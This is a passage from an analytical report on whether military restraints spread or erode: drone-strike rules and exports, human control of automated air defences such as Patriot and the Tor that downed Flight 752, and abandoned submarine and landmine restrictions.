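The second and third rows come from two White House documents, *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) and *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. President Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The next month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order strikes. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that the change also let them target a wider range of people. So the test for civilian harm is formally still in force, but fewer people outside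 the military now check whether a strike meets it.

### Whether other states copied the rule

The 2017 rules include the claim that American restraint "sets an example for other nations' use of force", but other governments had little to copy. The Obama administration published a fact sheet in 2013 and released the full guidance only in August 2016, with passages blacked out. A foreign ministry could adopt the phrase "near certainty" without learning how American officials decided they had met that standard.

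Britain was the state most likely to follow the example. Its crews flew American Predators over Iraq from 2004 in a joint task force, and it began flying its own Reapers in 2007, so its officers had years to absorb American practice. But Britain does not appear to have published an equivalent of the 2013 guidance, and its defence ministry has resisted releasing information that would let outsiders judge what its crews do. Drone Wars UK asked only for the number of Reaper sorties outside the declared operation against Islamic State. The ministry refused, arguing that future missions depended on "a degree of ambiguity".

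Pakistan announced the first strike by its own armed drone, the Burraq, in September 2015, and has released little about its use since. Turkey began using the TB2 in 2016 against the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, and later carried out drone strikes in Syria and Iraq. There is no public sign that either country adopted the near-certainty rule.

The American legal justification has closer parallels abroad. The 2013 test of whether a local government "cannot or will not" act is part of a wider argument that a state may use force against a group on foreign soil when the government there is unwilling or unable to stop it. In July 2015 Turkey told the UN Security Council that Syria was neither able nor willing to stop attacks from its territory. Two months later Britain told the council that it had killed a British member of Islamic State in a drone strike in Syria, which it described as self-defence.

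The evidence is too lopsided to conclude that states adopted the legal justification for drone strikes but not the limits on them. The UN Charter requires states to report the use of force in self-defence, but nothing requires them to publish a threshold for civilian harm. Justifications would therefore be easier to find even if both had spread equally. Turkey had been sending troops into Iraq to fight the PKK long before it owned an armed drone, so it didn't need the American example. Pakistan's announced strikes were on its own territory, so they required no justification for using force abroad. Some governments offer no justification at all. When Niger accused Chad of a drone attack in October 2026, Chad denied it.

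Still, Acharya's finding that borrowers prefer ideas that strengthen their own authority would predict the same pattern. The justification widens a government's options and requires almost nothing to adopt. The near-certainty standard requires long surveillance and good informants, and it means letting some targets go.

### What sellers asked for

The main international limit on drone exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime, was designed for missiles. Seven countries set it up in 1987 as a voluntary arrangement to slow the spread of vehicles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it now has 35 partners. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres falls into Category I, and partners should start from "a strong presumption to deny"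 its export. They have more discretion over smaller drones. The TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so Turkey, a partner, could sell it without facing that presumption. China is not a partner, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

Partners are supposed to weigh six factors before an export, including the buyer's missile programme and the risk that terrorists will get the item, but none concerns civilian harm. The regime kept large drones from many states that wanted them, but it placed no limits on buyers' targeting.

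American law also restricts what buyers may do with American weapons and forbids them to pass the weapons on without permission. Sales of the largest drones include regular consultations about their use. These conditions depend on monitoring, but in Yemen the US government hardly monitored how its customers used their weapons.

In October 2016 the United States tried to get other countries to accept common standards for armed drones through a joint declaration. *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation* (Lin-Greenberg, 2016) lists its five principles: international law applies to armed drones; exports should respect existing arms control arrangements; sellers should consider whether a buyer has kept its past obligations; states should report transfers; and states should keep discussing more detailed standards. The declaration contained no threshold for civilian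 harm and no penalty.

*U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) reports that 48 countries had signed by the end of that month. China, Israel, France and the United Arab Emirates had not. Turkey and Ethiopia are also missing from JD Supra's list of first signatories. Nigeria signed but later carried out air strikes on villagers. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called the effort "desirable and needed" but thought its standards for responsible transfer and use were too low.

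The United States then began to loosen its own controls. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category, and the Biden administration kept that policy. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an anonymous official who said the change would make America "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100 Reaper-type drones, was likely to benefit first. The Jerusalem Post names the UAE among the other countries that could now buy. In November 2026, Drone Wars UK still listed only Chinese and Turkish armed drones in Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

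### What competition rewarded

Lin-Greenberg warned in 2016 that strict conditions would send buyers to other sellers, and gave Jordan as an example. Jordan, a close American partner that had lost patience with Washington's refusals, got six Chinese CH-4B drones that year. It was reportedly unhappy with their performance and put them up for sale.

Other customers of China had similar trouble. Several of Algeria's CH-4s crashed, apparently in testing or training, and by 2019 Iraq may have had only one in working order. Many buyers then chose Turkish drones, which had done well in recent wars. Because buyers suffer when their drones crash, competition between suppliers rewarded reliability, one of the qualities that safety testing is meant to ensure, but it gave no comparable reward for sparing civilians.

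Competition also weakens a supplier's threats. In the adoption model's invented units, a staff-heavy review in a fast war imposes a burden of 7 on an army and gives it a benefit of 4, so the army keeps the review only if dropping it would bring a further loss of at least 3. Suppose the supplier threatens a cut-off that would mean a loss of 3, but the army can switch to a rival at a loss of only 1. Dropping the review then means a total loss of 4 + 1 = 5, which is less than the burden of 7, so the army drops it. The same could happen with AI targeting tools once several suppliers offer them.

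Turkey has leverage over its drone customers because they depend on it for guided munitions, spare parts and software upgrades, according to *Turkey's Drone Industry*, from the British research institute BISI. It could stop supplying bombs after a massacre. But BISI also describes Turkey's export controls as permissive compared with American and European ones. Turkey's leverage is also weakening in places, since a state that makes its own parts is less vulnerable to a cut-off. Saudi Arabia has agreed to co-produce the Akinci, Turkey's larger armed drone, and Kazakhstan is to build a different Turkish model.

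### The UAE in Libya

The UAE was the largest buyer of Chinese drones, accounting for 22 percent of China's sales up to 2018, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*. The UAE flew armed Chinese drones in Yemen and in Libya, where it backed the commander Khalifa Haftar against the government in Tripoli. Libya had been under a UN arms embargo since 2011.

In January 2020 a missile killed 26 cadets on the grounds of a military academy in Tripoli. A BBC investigation later concluded that a Wing Loong II drone had fired the missile, which was Chinese, and that the UAE was operating those drones from Al-Khadim, an air base in eastern Libya. The cadets were unarmed, but people in military training are not clearly civilians, so the attack is better evidence that the UAE ignored the arms embargo on Libya than of how it treated civilians. The terms of the Chinese sale are secret, but any limits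 they placed on where the UAE could fly the drones had no visible effect.

The UAE remained an attractive customer. In July 2020 the US State Department approved the sale of armed Reapers to it, but the Biden administration then paused the deal. Turkey had flown TB2s against the UAE's side in Libya, yet by September 2022 it had reportedly delivered 20 of them to the UAE, and Akincis followed by January 2025. In August 2026 satellite images showed two Akincis at Al-Khadim.

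### Ethiopia and the Dedebit strike

Ethiopia's government fought Tigrayan forces from late 2020 and acquired drones from several countries at once. Drone Wars UK lists reports of Chinese Wing Loongs, Turkish TB2s and Iranian Mohajer-6s, as well as smaller drones that the UAE allegedly supplied.

On 7 January 2022 a drone strike killed more than 50 people at a school in Dedebit, north-western Tigray, where displaced families were sheltering. Debris from the site included parts of the MAM-L, a small Turkish guided bomb that the TB2 carries. A school housing displaced people belongs on a no-strike list, but it is not known whether Ethiopia's air force kept such a list or whether Turkey asked it to.

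The UN and other international bodies condemned Ethiopia's drone strikes, but two years after Dedebit, local media reported that the country had also received Akincis. In January 2026, a Russian Orion-E appeared at an Ethiopian air show, apparently Russia's first export of that drone. Ethiopia had so many suppliers that it could have kept flying drones even if Turkey had cut it off. In October 2026, several more strikes in Ethiopia caused civilian casualties.

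Burkina Faso shows the same sequence with one main supplier. Turkey delivered five TB2 drones in spring 2022. That August the army admitted that air strikes had killed up to 37 civilians, and victims' families said that drones had carried out the strikes. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch reported further civilian deaths, and by April the country had at least two Akinci drones. The deaths did not stop deliveries, although Turkey may have raised them in private.

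### America's example and the buyer's war

Critics of the United States reply that it had no consistent restraint for anyone to copy. In 2016 the Obama administration declared the Libyan city of Sirte an area of active hostilities, which exempted an air campaign there from the 2013 rules, according to Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8*. The administration thus set the rules aside when the fighting became intense, in the same country where the UAE later flew its drones.

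The critics are right that the rule was narrow, and this affects how the foreign cases should be judged. Ethiopia was fighting a full-scale war in Tigray, and Burkina Faso is fighting an insurgency at home. American officials would probably have classed both conflicts as active hostilities, where they did not apply the near-certainty standard themselves, so it is wrong to say that these governments fell short of the American drone standard. It is fairer to judge them by the law of war and ordinary targeting procedure, both of which protect a school full of displaced people.

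Another reply is that civilian harm depends on the war and the government, and hardly at all on who sold the drone. Much of the evidence supports this. Albania uses TB2s to patrol its borders and the Maldives uses them to watch the sea, while strikes with the same model have killed civilians in Burkina Faso. Ethiopia also did not need drones to kill civilians. An air strike on a market at Togoga in Tigray killed dozens of people in June 2021, months before photographs confirmed that Ethiopia had armed drones.

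A count of deaths by supplier would be a misleading measure of how well each supplier's conditions worked. The United States sold its large drones mostly to NATO allies that were not fighting wars at home, while Turkey sold to many states that were. Turkey's customers would therefore have caused more deaths with their drones even if both suppliers had imposed identical conditions.

But the supplier still affects what a violent government can do. A drone can circle for hours over a town that a jet would cross in seconds, and no pilot dies if it is shot down. These features make strikes easier to order, but the extra time also gives the crew more chance to notice children in a schoolyard. Which effect is larger depends on what the crew is ordered to look for, and a seller could influence that through training. Turkey already trains many of its customers' crews, including Kenya's and Malaysia's,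 so it could teach restraint. Ethiopia would be a good place to measure the supplier's influence, because its air force has flown drones from at least three countries in the same war. The comparison would require the air force's strike logs, which it has not released.

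## Human control of automated air defences

Of the older military technologies, air defence comes closest to AI targeting software, because a machine proposes a target and a person must quickly accept or reject it. A crew with a missile coming towards it may have a minute to decide, and relies on a computer to identify the object on its screen, whereas a drone crew can watch a suspected target for hours before attacking. Air defence also leaves better evidence, because when a crew shoots down a friendly jet or an airliner, there is wreckage, a list of the dead and usually an official inquiry.

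### Two ways to fire a Patriot

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object by its flight path and its response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode an operator authorises each shot, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

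Engineers describe an operator who makes each decision as "in the loop", and one who supervises the machine and steps in when necessary as "on the loop". A system with an operator on the loop will still fire if the operator is distracted, whereas one with an operator in the loop will not.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot air defence system as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot there during a nuclear war was a tolerable risk. Patriot covers lower and busier airspace, and early studies found its software too "brittle" for the job because it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews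 in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode anyway, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Because that one war had gone well, the Army became confident in the automatic mode and dropped a restraint on its own weapon. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

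### The shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot air-defence computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Their missile killed the jet's pilot and navigator.

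The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found faults with both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Its computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, but the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly,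 engage early and trust the system.

Three days later an American F-16 pilot, whose aircraft a Patriot radar had targeted, fired on the radar, according to FlightGlobal.

Commanders now wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

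This accident matters for anyone designing an approval step. The commanders had added a human decision, but its effect depended on a setting elsewhere in the system, and the person deciding did not have that setting in mind.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, identified three main shortfalls. First, IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, Patriot, the Navy's ships and the radar aircraft overhead did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. Such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

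Those numbers explain how a very accurate system could still be dangerous. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile, an error rate of 0.005 percent. Over the whole war, that gives

41,000 / 20,000 ≈ 2 false targets,

compared with nine real ones, so 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18 percent, of the proposed targets are friendly. This is only a rough illustration, since many flights never came near a Patriot. But two of the system's eleven engagements did hit friendly aircraft. A crew that had heard only about the tiny error rate would not expect nearly one target in five to be wrong.

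Patriot did well at its main task of intercepting missiles. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It therefore did not recommend giving up automation. It wanted a working identification friend or foe (IFF) system, better links between systems, and new software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

### What the Army changed

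The first change came during the war, after the F/A-18 loss, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Each shot now needed approval from an Air Force authority with a wider view of the sky. This was often too slow to be practical against ballistic missiles, and Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

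The Army later added more oversight to its chain of decisions. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to query the system to find out why it had classified a track as hostile. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army accepting that the system is sometimes wrong.

The Army did not make courses substantially longer, however, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when something unexpected happened. Hawley predicted the original accidents, so he has some reason to stress that the Army ignored him. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently criticised the same habit of trusting the software.

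The optimistic theory of diffusion predicts that forces will keep constraints that protect their own side. Patriot should have been an easy case because the victims were American and British airmen. But 14 years later, the Army had mostly made the changes it could write into software or add to an existing course. Changes that required more of its soldiers' time, which would count as organisational under adoption-capacity theory, had lagged.

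### The Gettysburg

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, is an automated system that helps a warship track threats and direct its weapons. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthis. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived.

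In this case the captain decided to fire, so an automatic mode was not the cause. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been unreliable, and had gone down for about three hours that evening. Investigators described the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

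The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The Navy relieved the captain. It also found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. It has begun 15 training initiatives as well.

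The equipment and the service differed from those of 2003, and a fleet under frequent attack has reasons to shoot early. Still, the Defense Science Board had reported poor identification data, weak links to other units and misplaced trust in equipment two decades earlier. If the US Navy had not fully learned from those findings, foreign buyers of Patriot are very unlikely to have done so automatically.

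### Other Patriot operators

Four coalition nations fielded 22 Patriot fire units in the 2003 war, alongside up to 40 American ones. CSIS's *Patriot* reports that 18 countries operate the system. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not discuss whether the allied crews relied on the automatic mode as heavily as the Americans did, or whether their governments changed anything afterwards.

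Each lesson has a plausible route to these countries, but it is harder to show that it reached them. Narrower classification criteria and clearer displays can arrive in a software upgrade, which a buyer needs little organisational capital to install. Training is different, because each country decides how long its courses last and how long operators stay in the job. Central approval of each shot would be the hardest to copy, since it requires a headquarters that can see the whole airspace and answer within seconds.

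Britain learned much about the Tornado's loss because the two allies investigated together. The Royal Air Force's inquiry had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses of both nationalities. It recommended sending its full report to the American boards and having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did. A country that bought Patriot ten years later would have had no such access. Officers elsewhere have studied the case. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, lists as its first lesson that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them". The article shows interest in the accident, but it is not evidence that any foreign Patriot crew trains differently because of it.

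On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", and rumours blamed Patriot. But The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) reported that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three. Unconfirmed videos appear to show it attacking at close range with a heat-seeking missile. If so, a pilot within sight of the aircraft made the mistake, and the incident is not evidence of how Kuwait supervises automated batteries. The loss of an American F-16 on 4 December is not evidence of this either, since Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that another American aircraft fired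 on it.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were on their highest alert for a counterattack.

The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and usually has a crew of three or four. Iran says the crew moved it during the night and failed to realign it with north. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) puts the error at 107 degrees; the final report changed this to 105. The airliner was approaching from the south-east, where the airport is, but seemed to the operator to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

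| Time (UTC, within about 3 seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:23:48 | Air traffic control asks the military to clear the flight, and the military does so |
| 02:43:56 | The Tor operator detects a target |
| 02:44:21 | The operator tries to report it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 02:44:41 | With no reply, the operator fires |
| 02:44:59 | The first missile detonates near the aircraft |
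| 02:45:11 | The operator fires again |
| 02:48:23 | The aircraft crashes |

Under Iran's procedure, an operator who could not reach the coordination centre was not allowed to fire. The operator waited 20 seconds and fired anyway. A coded lock like those used on nuclear weapons would have prevented the shot, but the Tor evidently had none, so the rule worked only if a frightened operator obeyed it.

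Iran's military had cleared the flight about 20 minutes earlier, so its air-defence network already held information that could have saved the aircraft. Nobody outside Iran knows whether that information reached the Tor. The airliner's transponder, which broadcasts its identity, was working normally. But according to experts cited in Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Russian identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may use a different radio band from civilian transponders. An adopter that places such a weapon near an international airport has to supply another means of recognising airliners.

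Canadian investigators accept much of Iran's account but not its emphasis on a single operator. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls Iran's sequence of events plausible but notes that Iran has provided no evidence for it. Global Affairs Canada found nothing to suggest that anyone knowingly attacked an airliner, but asks why the other crew members and the unit's commanders did not step in. Four other flights had left the airport since the vehicle supposedly moved, and each should have appeared in the wrong place on the unit's screen. Iran replies that the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which would explain why nobody noticed. The Canadians find it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert left its radar idle for an hour.

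Canada's criticism of Iran's secrecy is fair, although Canada has a stake in the dispute because 63 of the passengers had booked with Canadian travel documents. Iran treated the military's conduct as outside the scope of its safety investigation and has not released the unit's recordings. It has not explained how it trained the operator, who may have been an instructor on the system. In July 2020 Iran said that new military measures had made a repeat improbable, but outsiders cannot check those measures.

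Iran also had reason to know the danger. In 1988 the American Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an accident that led to international guidance on protecting airliners from military activity. Despite this experience, Iran did not close its airspace in 2020.

### What a crew needs in order to refuse

The US Defense Department has long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone at the console. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in effect. A military that adopts such a system and copies only the rule requiring a human decision will have someone at the console, but that person may not be able to catch a mistake.

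One requirement is training on difficult cases. In Hawley's experience, automation increases the need for skill, although many people believe the opposite, and a force that buys targeting software to save staff may hope to spend less on training too. Operators who mostly watch get little practice, yet they must understand the system well enough to spot its rare errors. An American general described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long periods without errors also encourage automation bias, because people stop making checks that never seem to find anything. Before 2003, Patriot training consisted largely of rote drills, which left crews, like the software, poorly equipped for unusual situations.

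Crews have to learn when the machine is reliable. If they distrusted it in general and second-guessed every track, a mass missile attack could overwhelm them. Training also cannot make up for a badly designed tool. *Machine Failing* (2024) connects the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents to the way the military buys and develops software. It also cites the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software.

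The crew also needs identification data from a source other than the system it is checking. The Patriot and Tor operators had little except the track on their screens, so looking again would have shown them the same mistake. For targeting software, the equivalent is an up-to-date no-strike list or a report from someone near the target.

Time to decide is harder to provide in air defence than in most targeting. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the Tor operator fired 45 seconds after detecting the airliner. The US Army's goal of a thousand targeting decisions an hour would give a cell of 20 people hardly more time for each decision. But an air-defence crew hurries because a missile may be about to kill it. An officer reviewing a warehouse as a possible target is rarely in such danger, so a force that allows only a minute for that decision has usually chosen that limit itself.

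Finally, people need the authority to refuse, and some protection when they use it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An operator who held fire and let a real missile through would expect worse than a reprimand, and will tend to shoot unless commanders make clear that they accept some missed targets. A force can also decide in advance what a crew should do when headquarters doesn't answer. Iran's rule was that the crew should not launch, but nothing in the vehicle enforced it. Engineers could build a launcher that locks when it loses contact with headquarters, though an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the radio. It would be much less risky for targeting software to hold a strike request until approval arrives,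 because in most cases the force would lose a target and not the crew.

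## Restraints abandoned under threat: submarines and landmines

The Tor operator who shot down Flight 752 broke a standing rule after 20 seconds without an answer. Governments have also deliberately abandoned restraints they had accepted by treaty. Germany promised in 1936 to protect the crews of merchant ships that its submarines attacked, but abandoned the promise within a year of going to war. Five European states observed a ban on anti-personnel landmines for 13 years or more, then withdrew from it while still at peace.

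### A place of safety

In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. A 1922 treaty on the subject never took effect, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936). The naval powers tried again in London in 1930, and Article 22 of that treaty held submarines to the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a "place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if nearby land, or another vessel able to pick people up, made them safe in the existing weather.

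Most of the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936. *Submarine and Place of Safety* explains that the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan therefore signed a protocol confirming the article and invited other states to join. Germany joined that November. This attracted much attention, according to a 1937 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

The rule burdened submarines much more than cruisers. A submarine's main advantage is that its target can't see it, but it had to surface to stop and search a ship. On the surface, a single deck gun could pierce its hull, and the merchant ship could radio its position. It also had no spare sailors to take the ship into port and no room for dozens of prisoners. *Down Went McGinty*, a 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article, concluded that an ordinary submarine could not by itself provide a place of safety in the open sea.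 Far from land, a submarine captain who obeyed the rule usually had to let the ship go.

According to the article, merchant sailors who expected a torpedo and a night in an open boat might as well take extreme risks to escape, but they could stop if they trusted the submarine's crew to protect them. Each side therefore had less reason to follow the rules once it doubted that the other would.

### How three navies dropped the rule

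German submarines went to war in September 1939 with orders to follow the rules. On the first evening of the war with Britain, a submarine commander mistook the British liner *Athenia* for an armed cruiser and torpedoed it without warning, killing more than 100 people. The British government concluded that Germany had already begun unrestricted warfare. Over the next few weeks the German navy loosened its orders, first letting captains sink ships that used their radios after being ordered to stop, and then letting them attack most enemy merchant ships without warning. In August 1940 Germany declared a zone around Britain in which submarines could sink nearly any ship on sight.

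Germany could cite British conduct at each step. Britain had armed many merchant ships and told their crews to report submarines by radio and ram them if possible. A ship that followed these instructions was arguably resisting, or acting as part of the navy.

Britain kept to the rules for seven months. In April 1940, as Germany invaded Denmark and Norway, it allowed its submarines to sink ships on sight in nearby waters. The United States abandoned them fastest, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

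The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the protocol. It did not base his sentence on these violations, citing a British order to sink ships on sight and American practice in the Pacific. All three states remained parties to the protocol during the war but did not follow it in practice. The protocol is still in force, and lagen.nu lists 53 parties.

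### Legro and the gas that armies left in storage

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared submarine warfare, strategic bombing and chemical weapons, all of which governments had tried to restrain before the Second World War. Submarine warfare escalated soon after the fighting began and bombing did later, but the main powers in Europe never used their chemical weapons against one another.

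Legro attributes the difference to organisational culture, the beliefs that members of an armed service share about how to fight. A service plans and trains for the way of fighting it favours, and this limits the options it can offer ministers when war comes. German submarine officers had built their tactics around attacks on merchant shipping, which the rules restricted. The Royal Navy expected battleships to decide a war at sea and had given little thought to using submarines against merchant shipping.

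Gas had few supporters in any army. Officers who remembered it from the First World War thought it slowed an advance and burdened their own troops. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The gas killed sailors and townspeople, but neither side treated the accident as a reason to start using chemical weapons. The sinking of the *Athenia* was also a mistake, but it convinced Britain that the submarine rules had already failed.

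Law alone cannot explain this pattern, because the submarine rules were at least as precise as the 1925 protocol against gas. Technology cannot explain it either, because gas had caused mass casualties in the previous war, and Germany now had nerve agents that its enemies lacked.

The American case is a serious objection to Legro's theory. Before the war the US Navy trained its submarine crews mainly to attack warships, so its culture should have kept it within the rules about as long as Britain's did. But the Navy abandoned the rules on the first day of its war against Japan, an island empire that depended on imported oil. The German case also has a simpler explanation. Germany's surface fleet could not defeat Britain's, so submarines were its best means of cutting off British trade, whatever its officers believed. Culture helps to explain Britain's delay, but it seems to have mattered less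 where breaking the rules promised a large military advantage.

Another common explanation for the restraint on gas is reciprocity, in which each side holds back because the other does and would retaliate if it stopped. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security*, argue that reciprocity does not fully explain the restraint. They list wars in which armies did not use gas even though they had no reason to fear it in return, including the Korean War and France's war in Algeria. The United States also did not use gas against Japan. Fear of retaliation was therefore not the only restraint. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate in kind.

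### Limiting mines and banning them

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on or disturbs it, and it may remain dangerous for decades. Governments tried to reduce this danger through technical limits and then through a ban.

The technical limits are in a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that states revised in 1996. New anti-personnel mines must give at least as strong a signal on a metal detector as 8 grams of iron. At least 90 percent of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. They must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days. Mines laid by hand do not need these mechanisms if the army marks, fences and guards the minefield and clears it before leaving.

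The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted these limits. The limits were modest because every state in the talks had to agree, including the heaviest users of mines, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains. States could also take up to nine years to meet some of them.

Campaigners wanted a complete ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months and sign one, without waiting for the countries that objected. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. Members of the Ottawa Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. By 2025 the convention had 166 members, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a summary of the campaigners' annual report.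 Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

Small and middle powers spread the ban on anti-personnel mines without the leading military states. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban seems to have influenced some countries outside it. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States made no new anti-personnel mines after the ban took effect and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002.

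### Why five states left

Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia joined the ban between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012. ReliefWeb reports that Finland finished destroying a stockpile of one million mines in August 2015, and that Poland had destroyed more than a million by April 2016.

In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They argued in the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) that threats to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April, and all five governments formally notified the United Nations that summer.

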